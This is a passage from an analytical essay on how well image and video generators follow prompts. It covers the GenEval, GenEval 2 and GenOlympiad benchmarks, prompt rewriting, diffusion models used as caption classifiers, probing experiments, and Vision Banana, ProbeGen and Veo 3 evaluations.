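Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, tested DALL-E 3 more systematically. They showed 178 people grids of 18 pictures made from one prompt and asked them to click on every picture that matched it. For physical relations, such as "a teacup near a potato", participants judged that a picture matched 45% of the time on average, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. For numbers, the rate fell from about 75% when the prompt asked for one object to about 9% when it asked for six. Relations that are more common in books also tended to get better ratings (rank correlation 0.43). This is some evidence that DALL-E 3 relied on familiar arrangements, though it comes from only 35 prompts.

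The test of negation used prompts like "something that is not a potato", and agreement was 12.3%. The researchers got that figure by switching off DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting. Normally GPT-4, a language model, rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. With rewriting switched on, agreement rose to 40.7%. About 13% of the rewritten prompts replaced the potato with something else, such as an apple, and the researchers expected those to work almost every time. Another 71% suggested other objects but still mentioned the potato, which often appeared in the image. So in 2024 the language model already accounted for much of the system's limited success with the word "not".

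Current models pass some of these old tests. Imagen 4 still failed the horse prompt all four times Marcus retried it in *Image generation* (2025). But GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro passed a version of it in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro*, where OpenAI's older GPT-4o image model failed. GPT-Image-2 passed it too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has shared a GPT-Image-2 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle.

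These passes only partly answer Marcus's objection. The Decoder's prompt specifies that the horse is on top, the astronaut is underneath, and the picture must be "100% unambiguous". Similarly careful wording already worked on Imagen in 2022. The horse-riding-an-astronaut prompt has also been famous for four years, so developers may have trained on it. Marcus tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by asking ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, and got a tree growing out of the monkey.

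Image models have improved at drawing a labelled bicycle but still make mistakes. Imagen 4 labelled the parts with invented words. ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew a bicycle that Marcus found impressive at first sight in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (2026), but it labelled the large rear gear as the rear brake and pointed a spoke label at empty space. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* collected more mislabelled diagrams in August 2026.

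The evidence on negation and number is thinner. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with no bridge in July 2025, after drawing the bridge all three times in November 2024, but the July result is a single picture. Counting remains a weakness even of strong models. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026), the two best systems tested lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes.

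### GenEval and its grader

A handful of famous prompts is too few to measure progress, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method. One of the most widely used is *GenEval*, introduced by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023). It has 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding, which means putting each colour on the right object. An object detector, a network trained to find and name the things in a photograph, checks for the requested objects. For a prompt such as "three cups", it has to find three. For position, a program compares the locations of the objects, and another vision model checks the colours. *ReNO* (2024) explains that the published score is an average over four pictures made from different starting noise.

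GenEval scores rose from 0.61 at the benchmark's release to about 0.90 for recent models. *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 with a method that repeatedly checks and revises a picture, and it got every two-object prompt right. At scores this high, the grader's mistakes can matter more than the model's.

Suppose the detector wrongly fails 8% of correct pictures and never passes an incorrect one. If a model gets 60 of 100 pictures right, the detector adds about five false failures to the 40 real ones, which hardly matters. If a model gets 98 right, the detector adds about eight false failures to the two real ones, so the reported score is 0.90 and about four in five reported failures are correct pictures.

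*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with the ratings that four people gave to 500 pictures. GenEval's scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.030), though the prompts were not GenEval's own, which weakens this evidence. The paper's new grader did only modestly better, with a correlation of 0.222, or 0.104 without rounding the average human ratings, so even new automatic graders of this kind can be unreliable.

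### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues published a replacement, GenEval 2, in 2025. It has 800 prompts, which vary in how many separate requirements they contain. A prompt for three red cups to the left of four blue bowls, for example, specifies two objects, two numbers, two colours and a position. The scoring method, called Soft-TIFA, no longer depends on an object detector. A model that can answer questions about pictures checks each requirement, and the method records the probability $q_k$ that it gives to the correct answer. There are two ways to combine the probabilities for a prompt with $K$ requirements:

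$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} q_k\Big)^{1/K}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of requirements a picture meets. The geometric mean (GM) is low if any one requirement fails. If three requirements each have a probability of 0.99 and the fourth has 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.31.

In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter version of the diffusion model FLUX.2 klein. It scored 79.06% on the arithmetic mean and 34.16% on the geometric mean, so it usually gets each detail right but often gets at least one wrong. The gap between the two scores is large for a model released when GenEval was nearly saturated.

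Mun and colleagues then raised the geometric mean to 71.46% without changing the image model. Their system uses a vision-language model to turn the prompt into a fixed checklist. Specialised vision tools do most of the checking of each image against the list, and the system then either edits the faulty part or starts again. It ran the image model an average of 13.6 times per prompt. Generating 32 images and keeping the one with the best overall match to the prompt reached only 41.60%.

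FLUX.2 klein can therefore draw many scenes that it usually gets wrong, provided something else identifies the mistake. Marcus made a similar point about Imagen, which was also capable of producing the right picture. But the separate checking system determines what the prompt requires and whether a picture meets it, so the gain is evidence of what the image model can draw more than of what it understands. The checklist also resembles the benchmark's list of requirements, which probably helps the score.

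### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is the hardest recent test. Its 801 prompts cover nine abilities and average about 200 words. They are hard because they contain exact constraints, not just because they list many objects. The table gives an example of each ability, with the percentage of tasks on which two leading models met every hard constraint.

| Ability | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 |
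|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | Twelve rhyming lines, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 |
| Counterfactual instructions | The football team with the lowest score celebrates its loss | 27.8 | 23.0 |
| Symbolic systems | A molecule drawn from its formula in chemical notation | 25.6 | 20.5 |
| Long-range consistency | A comic character with the same hat and rings in every panel | 24.4 | 9.8 |
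| Quantity and precision | 35 objects, or an exact angle | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights landing in different places | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| World knowledge | Clocks with the right time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| All tasks | | 23.9 | 14.9 |

Each task has easy and hard questions, and a picture that fails any easy question scores zero. For the dice task, an easy question is whether the picture contains many dice, and the hard questions are whether there are 23 dice and whether they add up to 131. Under strict scoring, a picture has to pass every hard question. Relaxed scoring gives partial credit, for example to a picture with 23 dice that add up to 130. Under relaxed scoring, Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 29.6.

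Hu and colleagues' grader uses a vision model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark each die in the picture, check the marks and try again if they are bad. An ordinary program then counts the marks and adds up the numbers. They use this method because the vision model often gets the count wrong when asked for it directly. On 117 questions that needed such marks, the grader's answers matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the vision model answered directly. Over all 365 questions in the human study, agreement was 95.3%.

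If the vision model cannot mark a picture properly, the researchers drop that task from the image model's score. They dropped more tasks for weaker models, which may inflate those models' scores if the dropped pictures were mostly bad. Repeating the whole test on GPT-Image-2.5 gave a strict score of 14.2 instead of 14.9, so the overall figures are fairly stable.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the prompts. They showed the language model Claude Opus 5 examples of typical failures by GPT-Image-2 and had it suggest about 1,600 task ideas. They then tried the tasks on five image models and kept only those that most of the models got wrong or did poorly on. A score of 23.9 therefore does not mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three quarters of ordinary requests. Abdoli and colleagues gave it 84.8 out of 100 on 48 long descriptions of real photographs, the hardest in their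 collection. The comparison between the two leading models is also not entirely fair, because the examples of failure came from an earlier GPT-Image model.

The strict score rose with each release of GPT-Image, from 5.2 for version 1 to 6.0 for version 1.5, 10.2 for version 2 and 14.9 for version 2.5. The score for world knowledge rose much more slowly, from 3.9 to 6.8. Among the weaker models with downloadable weights, newer or larger ones were not always better. Three sizes of the Sana model, from 0.6 to 4.8 billion parameters, all scored between 1.0 and 1.4.

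### Rewritten prompts and pictures drawn by code

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 received them. The rewriting was meant to keep the original constraints, and the image model and grader stayed the same. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra drew the pictures without an image generator, by writing a web page with JavaScript that draws the shapes. The table gives strict scores.

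| Ability | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
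| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| All tasks | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

The largest change is in latent computation, where the picture depends on a result that the prompt doesn't state. GPT-Image-2.5's score in this category rose from 6.5 to 55.8. For example, a prompt for 23 dice adding up to 131 requires the image model to find 23 suitable numbers. A language model can find them and put them in the prompt, such as sixteen sixes and seven fives, so that the image model only has to draw them.

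The gain seems to depend on a rewriter that can solve the problem. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built specifically to improve prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

The spatial reasoning score fell instead, from 18.4 to 12.5, but this is weak evidence that rewriting does harm. Each ability had about 89 prompts on average, so the drop amounts to around five pictures. The relaxed score hardly changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. Scores also vary between runs, and when the researchers ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice on identical prompts, its score on symbolic systems differed by seven points. It is safer to conclude that rewriting did not help with spatial tasks.

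The two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most informative comparison, because the same language model used an image generator in one and a web browser in the other to produce the picture. On five of the nine abilities, including latent computation and text, the scores are within three points of each other. This is good evidence that the language model did most of the reasoning on those tasks and that its mistakes limited the scores.

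On spatial reasoning, code scored more than twice as high as rewritten prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently work out the layout of some of these scenes, since it could specify them in code. Either prose is a poor way to convey exact geometry, or the image generator can't follow such instructions even when they are clear, and the scores don't show which. Code also scored higher on symbolic systems, exact quantities and world knowledge, though the coding models had internet access, which may explain part of the gap on world knowledge.

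An image generator can still fail on difficult prompts when it is given a more exact plan. Conwell and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-4 laid out labelled boxes and a version of Stable Diffusion filled them in. Agreement on the relation prompts was about 29%, well below DALL-E 3's 45%. For a blanket covering a potato, the plan included a box for the potato, so Stable Diffusion drew a potato that should have been hidden. The image model was also weaker than DALL-E 3, so the layouts may not explain the whole gap.

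These results don't show that image generators do no reasoning. GPT-Image-2.5 still had to turn a long, detailed description into a consistent picture, which the models of 2022 could not have done. Hu and colleagues tested rewriting prompts with only one image generator, so the test doesn't show how much a weaker one would have gained. Giving the same rewritten prompts to a range of image models would be useful.

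GPT-6 Astra's lead over the image models is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected prompts that image models had failed, though they did not filter out those that coding models had failed. Its pictures scored lower on aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026), Willison reaches a similar view from practice. He prefers code for diagrams, posters and game graphics because he can edit every element afterwards, but thinks dedicated image models still have a place for photorealistic pictures. He had expected companies to need a specialised image model for design work, but language models kept improving until they could do much of it by writing code.

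A language model that produces only text, with a browser to display the result, does better on these prompts than any image generator in the test. A model therefore doesn't need to learn to generate pictures to have whatever general ability the prompts measure. So when a system that combines a language model with an image generator scores high, the score is little evidence that the image generator is generally intelligent.

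### What is known about the closed systems

OpenAI and Google have disclosed little about how their current image models work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the first model in the GPT-Image family as embedded in the language model GPT-4o, and calls it "an autoregressive model", unlike DALL-E, "which operates as a diffusion model". An autoregressive model predicts its output piece by piece, each from the earlier ones, as language models do with words.

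That does not rule out diffusion at a later stage. One of the sample pictures on OpenAI's launch page shows a whiteboard with the text "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". The text hints at a design in which a language-type network plans the picture in a compressed code and a diffusion model turns the code into an image. The AI newsletter Interconnects described a similar two-stage design as the best outside guess. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to tell diffusion-decoded images from autoregressively decoded ones, and its results on OpenAI's pictures also pointed to a diffusion decoder.

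Less is publicly known about later versions. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that OpenAI's research lead Boyuan Chen said the architecture of GPT-Image-2 was "revamped from scratch" but declined to say whether it uses diffusion. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes a thinking mode that uses the company's reasoning models and web search to develop a basic prompt before producing the final picture. Hu and colleagues created much the same division of labour by hand. There seems to be no public account of the architecture of GPT-Image-2.5.

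Google names its Nano Banana models after its Gemini language models, and Nano Banana Pro is officially Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google does not appear to have said whether the Nano Banana models use diffusion. Abdoli and colleagues identify FLUX.2 as a flow-matching model and Hunyuan 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, as autoregressive, but assign no type to Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana Pro scored 38.1 on latent computation, far above GPT-Image-2.5's 6.5. This may be because a language model reasons before the drawing starts, but this is a guess.

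The best GenOlympiad results therefore cannot be credited to diffusion. Only the results of models with a known design can be, and they are much lower. FLUX.2 dev had a strict score of 3.5, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's large version had 1.3. FLUX.2 pro, which Black Forest Labs offers only as an online service, scored 6.3. Even that score may not be due to diffusion alone, because FLUX.2 pro got 17.3 on latent computation while FLUX.2 dev got only 1.1. A hidden prompt-rewriting step like DALL-E 3's would explain the difference, but so might better training.

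FLUX.2 comes much closer to Nano Banana Pro when the prompt already describes the whole picture. On the 48 photograph descriptions, it scored 82.3 to Nano Banana Pro's 84.8, while on GenOlympiad Nano Banana Pro's strict score was nearly four times as high as FLUX.2's. The two tests are graded differently, and 48 prompts is a small sample. Still, we would expect this contrast if diffusion models are good at drawing what a prompt specifies but depend on something else to work out what it leaves out.

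## What image generators know about the scenes they draw

Image generators learn a good deal about the scenes they draw, including how far away things are and which colour belongs to which object. Their drawings are a poor test of this knowledge, because a model that paints a cube blue when prompted for a red one may never have learned to connect colours with objects, or may have learned this and failed to apply it. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by giving the network a finished picture and testing what information about the scene they can recover from the network. The results so far are good evidence of broad visual skill but much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

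### Choosing between captions

A denoiser usually removes noise better when it has the right caption, so any text-to-image diffusion model can serve as a classifier without further training. Software adds noise to a picture, runs the denoiser once with each candidate caption, and measures how far each estimate is from the noise it actually added. It repeats this for $N$ draws of noise at various levels and picks the caption with the lowest average error:

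$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \epsilon_i - \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i}, t_i, c)\rVert^2$$

The average is the training loss for a single picture. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) derive the method from Bayes' rule in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, using the loss in place of the negative log-likelihood of the picture given the caption. If all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the one with the lowest loss is the most probable.

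Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and a second caption swaps the colours. The errors in this table are invented, and each is a sum over the whole compressed grid.

| Noise added | "A red cube and a blue sphere" | "A blue cube and a red sphere" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9,210 | 9,211 | 1 |
| Medium, first draw | 2,480 | 2,502 | 22 |
| Medium, second draw | 2,655 | 2,674 | 19 |
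| Heavy | 310 | 316 | 6 |
| Average | 3,663.75 | 3,675.75 | 12 |

The correct caption's error is lower by 12, about a third of one per cent. By Bayes' rule, that difference would imply odds of roughly 160,000 to one in its favour, but the loss only roughly approximates the likelihood, so the ranking is more reliable than the odds.

Both captions have to be scored on the same noise. If the software had scored the correct caption only on the second medium draw and the swapped caption only on the first, the swapped one would have won, with an error of 2,502 against 2,655. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog. The error varied widely from one draw to the next, but the gap between the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier.

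Comparing captions also prevents small gains on texture from hiding a mistake about the scene, which can happen when researchers compare models by likelihood. The texture is the same under both captions, so most of its contribution cancels and the remaining difference comes from the words.

Medium noise usually works best for telling right captions from wrong ones. Under light noise, the colours are still visible, so the denoiser hardly needs the caption. Under heavy noise, too little of the picture is left to show that a caption is wrong. When Li and colleagues classified pet breeds using a single noise level, accuracy peaked at about the middle of the scale, but spreading the tests evenly over all levels worked better overall.

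### The first classifiers

Two groups published this method in March 2023. Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion beat the strongest CLIP-style models on Winoground, which pairs pictures with captions made of the same words in a different order, but trailed such models at naming objects. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) found Stable Diffusion and Imagen competitive with CLIP on a wide range of image datasets. In some settings, both could also match attributes to the right objects, which CLIP could not.

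Stable Diffusion is better than CLIP at matching colours to objects, even though it encodes its prompts with CLIP's own text encoder. The encoder's output must therefore contain some information about which colour goes with which object. Stable Diffusion may use this information better because its denoiser receives the vectors for all the words, whereas CLIP reduces a caption to one vector before comparing it with a picture.

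Clark and Jaini also tested pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most classifiers identify these pictures by texture. In a follow-up with Robert Geirhos, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), they found that Imagen went by shape in 99% of its decisions and Stable Diffusion in 93%, compared with 96% for people. This counts against the view that image generators learn little beyond texture. But Parti, a Google image generator that does not use diffusion, scored 92%, so the preference for shape may come more from learning to generate pictures than from diffusion.

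These classifiers are slow, which makes them more useful for research than for practical work. Li and colleagues' version took 18 seconds to identify the breed of one pet and about 1,000 seconds to choose among ImageNet's thousand categories. Clark and Jaini had already cut the computation up to a thousandfold by reusing the noise and dropping implausible captions early.

### Harder tests of composition

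The early successes with composition came from a few tests. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), some of whom later built the MOSAIC scenes, ran a broader comparison in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and five of CLIP on ten benchmarks and 33 tasks. Stable Diffusion 3 was the best at judging positions. CLIP usually did better on most other kinds of task, and the diffusion models were particularly weak at counting.

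The newest of the three, Stable Diffusion 3, draws complex scenes far better than its predecessors, yet its average accuracy as a classifier was 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. This seems to suggest that drawing well and recognising well are separate abilities. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the newest model scored lower because the test pictures looked unfamiliar, so they had each model generate pictures from GenEval's prompts. They kept only the pictures that all three human reviewers approved, then tested whether each model could pick out the right caption for its own pictures and for those of the other two.

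The better generators were also better at classifying their own pictures, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation is somewhat uncertain because the weaker models produced so few correct pictures to test. Only 6 of the 400 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from position prompts were correct. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy dropped by 33 to 40 percentage points on other models' pictures in tasks with two objects, colours or positions. It evidently relies on pictures looking like its own, which tend to be glossy, with the object in the centre.

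A small adjustment to how the noise levels were weighted recovered much of the lost accuracy. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3 got no correct answers at more than half of the noise levels, so averaging over every level obscured the useful ones. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each benchmark to learn how much weight to give each level. Accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects in simple rendered scenes, but only from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations in photographs.

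The adjustment changes a few weights in the final average and leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot add information to the network about which object is red. The denoiser must already have encoded the correct pairing of color and object, and the standard scoring method missed it. I think this is the clearest evidence that diffusion models can have more information about a scene than a simple test reveals.

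### Information that is present and information that is used

Another way to look for information is to read the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A linear probe is a very simple predictor trained on those numbers. To test for depth, researchers take the vector of activations $h$ at one point of the picture and estimate the distance there as

$$\hat{d} = w \cdot h + b$$

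Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the image model. If the probe works on new pictures, the activations contain depth in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A large network in place of the probe might compute depth itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the image model.

In the 2023 paper *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg applied linear probes to Stable Diffusion. The probes recovered the depth of the scene and the boundary between the main object and its background, although the model had trained on flat pictures without any depth measurements. Both appeared early in generation, before a person could make out much in the noisy picture, which fits with the layout forming before the texture.

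A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe for depth could do fairly well from activations that encode only height in the picture, because the floor in an indoor picture is usually at the bottom and close to the camera. Even a perfect record of depth might have no effect on what the model draws. To check, researchers can change the activations along the direction that the probe found. If the model uses the information, the picture should change to match. The main object might move, for instance. Chen and colleagues found that such interventions did alter the layout of the generated pictures, so the information plays some part in drawing them.

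In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 was the best model at judging positions, but only 113 of the 400 pictures it made from position prompts were correct. Its scores for judging and drawing are not directly comparable, because picking one of a few captions is easier than producing a correct scene. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that FLUX.2 klein can draw many scenes it usually gets wrong.

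This evidence makes it harder to argue that diffusion models learn only shallow image statistics. Depth and the separation of objects from their background are properties of the scene, and representing them helps a network predict pixels. But these properties are fairly basic, and a network could represent both without representing what an object such as a bicycle is for.

### Vision Banana

Probes and caption tests examine one property at a time. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues took a more direct approach by training Google's Nano Banana Pro a little further to answer standard vision problems with pictures. They call the resulting model Vision Banana.

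One such problem is segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to each object or category. The prompt specifies a colour for each category, such as red for the cat and yellow for the background, and the model paints over the photograph in those colours. Software then assigns each pixel to the category with the nearest colour. If the prompt is to mark every piece of garlic separately, the model picks the colours itself, because the number of pieces isn't known in advance.

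Depth takes more work because distances have no upper limit and colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first squeeze a distance of $d$ metres into the range from 0 to 1. With their settings, the formula is

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

An object one metre away gets a value of 0.17, one at two metres 0.31, and one at ten metres 0.75. The step from one metre to two takes up 13% of the range and the step from 50 metres to 51 about 0.1%, so nearby distances get most of the precision. Each value then becomes a colour on a path along the edges of the colour cube from black to white. Software can reverse both steps to recover the distance in metres. In a photograph of the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto, the model estimated a distance of 13.71 metres to one point, compared with 12.87 on Google Maps.

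The tuning was light by the researchers' description. They mixed the vision tasks into Nano Banana Pro's original training data "at a very low ratio", which they don't specify, and used none of the benchmarks' training pictures. The labels came from in-house models and computer-rendered scenes. The tuned model still drew about as well as the original. People preferred its pictures to the original's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

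On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 19 categories such as road and person, Vision Banana scored 69.9 and SAM 3 scored 65.2. SAM 3 is the latest of Meta's Segment Anything models, which specialise in segmentation. The score is the area shared by the model's answer and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, averaged over the categories. If a car fills 100 pixels and the model marks 100, of which 80 are right, the two cover 120 pixels and the score is 80/120, or 67.

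The usual measure of depth accuracy is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Vision Banana averaged 0.929 on four datasets and the specialist Depth Anything 3 averaged 0.918, but most of that lead comes from one dataset.

| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
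| DIODE (indoor) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana's average lead depends on DIODE, without which the specialist would be slightly ahead. It also did badly on nuScenes, another driving dataset, scoring 0.643 against 0.840 for the specialist UniK3D. But Vision Banana trained on no real depth measurements and worked without the camera information that Depth Anything 3 uses, so matching a specialist is still impressive.

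Specialist models still outperform image generators when they have trained on the same kind of data as the benchmark. One such model scored 84.2 on Cityscapes. On SA-Co/Gold, where models must find every instance of a named thing, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and Vision Banana 47.5.

Gemini language models helped Vision Banana on two of the benchmarks. On SA-Co/Gold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first determined whether the named object was in the picture. On ReasonSeg, where the request may describe an object only indirectly, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the object and gave Vision Banana a plainer description. Gemini contributed a lot to the SA-Co/Gold result. Vision Banana scored 47.5 overall, against 24.6 for the best rival not trained on that collection, but on outline quality alone it led the closest rival, DINO-X, by only 56.0 to 55.2. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that other systems would also benefit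 from such help. The street and depth results did not depend on Gemini.

They conclude that training on image generation teaches general visual understanding, much as predicting text does for language. They have strong evidence that the model has this understanding, but weaker evidence that it came from learning to generate images. Nano Banana Pro belongs to the Gemini family and Google has not disclosed its architecture, so some of the understanding may come from training on language or on recognising pictures. Settling this would require tuning a similar network that had never learned to generate images, and the paper does not include that comparison.

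### ProbeGen and generators without tuning

*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tests what released generators can do from a prompt alone. Its benchmark, ProbeGen (September 2026), prompts generators to draw a white mask over the target, a grey depth map in which brighter means closer, or a small red dot on every object to be counted. Fixed software converts each picture into an answer. For counting, it looks for round red spots that were not in the original photograph.

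The table compares Google's Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2 dev with the best specialist on each test. Segmentation scores measure overlap, so higher is better. Depth and counting figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| Test | Nano Banana 2 | FLUX.2 dev | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation from indirect requests (ReasonSeg) | 70.3 | 21.8 | 62.5 |
| Segmentation in paintings | 82.5 | 49.9 | 75.5 |
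| Segmentation in manga | 55.4 | 9.2 | 18.0 |
| Segmentation from direct descriptions (RefCOCO) | 70.4 | 31.1 | 79.4 |
| Indoor depth, error in % | 12.8 | no valid output | 4.5 |
| Counting, average error | 7.3 | no valid output | 16.7 |

The ReasonSeg result is the most striking, because Nano Banana 2 interpreted indirect requests without a separate language model. Asked for "the source of the dairy we eat", it marked the cow. The specialist pipelines use a language model that reasons through the request and calls SAM 3 as a tool. They scored 60.7 with a small language model and 62.5 with a larger one. Nano Banana Pro scored almost the same as Nano Banana 2 without any tuning, so Vision Banana probably had much of its ability on this kind of task before it was tuned.

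The generators also have an advantage on unusual material. Specialists train on photographs and lose much of their accuracy on manga, while the Nano Banana models lose less. These models may have seen plenty of manga in training, but probably very little with objects outlined, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the smaller loss. The specialists remain clearly better on familiar data. The best one on RefCOCO had trained on that benchmark, and the depth specialist's error was about a third of Nano Banana 2's. The depth specialist also processed 828 pictures a minute, while image generators process a handful at most.

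Language models that accept images counted even more accurately, with an average error of 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They only have to output a number, whereas the generator has to place every dot. Dots in a crowded scene may merge, so the method understates the generator's counting ability.

Because FLUX.2 dev has a known design, its poor results are more relevant to diffusion than Nano Banana's good ones, but they do not show that it lacks the information. Di and colleagues found that several generators failed by redrawing the scene or returning the photograph nearly unchanged, which left no answer to check for accuracy. The prompt's wording also strongly affected these weaker models. When the prompt added that the target should be white and everything else black, GPT-Image-2's overlap score on one segmentation test rose from 24.6 to 52.5, and that of ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 rose from 8.0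 to 40.1. The addition specified only the output colours, so neither model can have learned anything about the photographs from it.

Marigold and Lotus-2, two diffusion image generators that researchers trained further to estimate depth, give better evidence about diffusion. Their errors on the indoor photographs were 6.0% and 4.6%, close to the 4.5% of Depth Anything V2, the best specialist in the table. Diffusion training therefore seems to provide a good basis for perceiving depth, though a prompt alone may not be enough to make use of it. The open image editor Qwen-Edit had an error of 5.6% when prompted, but its training had included examples of depth estimation.

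The same caution applies to the proprietary models. "Zero-shot" here means that Di and colleagues gave the models no extra training, but nobody outside Google can check whether Nano Banana 2 had already been trained on similar tasks. No generator could reliably map surface normals, which record the direction each surface faces, from a prompt, yet Vision Banana learned to do so well after light tuning. This suggests that the models' abilities have gaps where they lack relevant training.

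### Mazes, symmetry and physics in video

Video generators produce many frames, so in principle they can work through a problem step by step. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, with no further training. In the maze test, a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

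Ten attempts make the result look better than it may be. If Veo 3 solved each maze with a probability of only 14% per attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten tries with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

The real rate for a single attempt may well be higher, because some mazes are easier than others. But someone who needs a correct path and cannot check it gets little benefit from the other nine videos.

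Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the sequence of frames may help a video model much as written reasoning helps a language model. The maze results support this only in part. Google's first Nano Banana model, which draws the whole path in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones, some of which Veo 3 solved.

In the symmetry test, Veo 3 had to complete a coloured pattern so that the right half mirrored the left. With the best wording, it got every cell right in 48% of familiar shapes and 68% of random patterns, counting the best frame in each video. With the worst wordings, it managed only 8% and 4%. Because the results depend so much on wording, a failure with one prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, but nobody could rely on the ability in practice.

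Visual analogies gave a clearer negative result. Veo 3 was shown one object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It could copy changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it did worse than the one in three expected from guessing. Taking the most common answer from several attempts lowered its accuracy further. Veo 3 turned or flipped the object along the wrong axis, so it had learned a systematic error.

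The physics tests used twelve attempts each, and the researchers judged the results themselves.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mirrored ball rolls through a room with correct reflections | 100% |
| A glass ball rolls through a room and inverts the view behind it | 92% |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 83% |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 58% |
| Objects fall on Earth | 50% |
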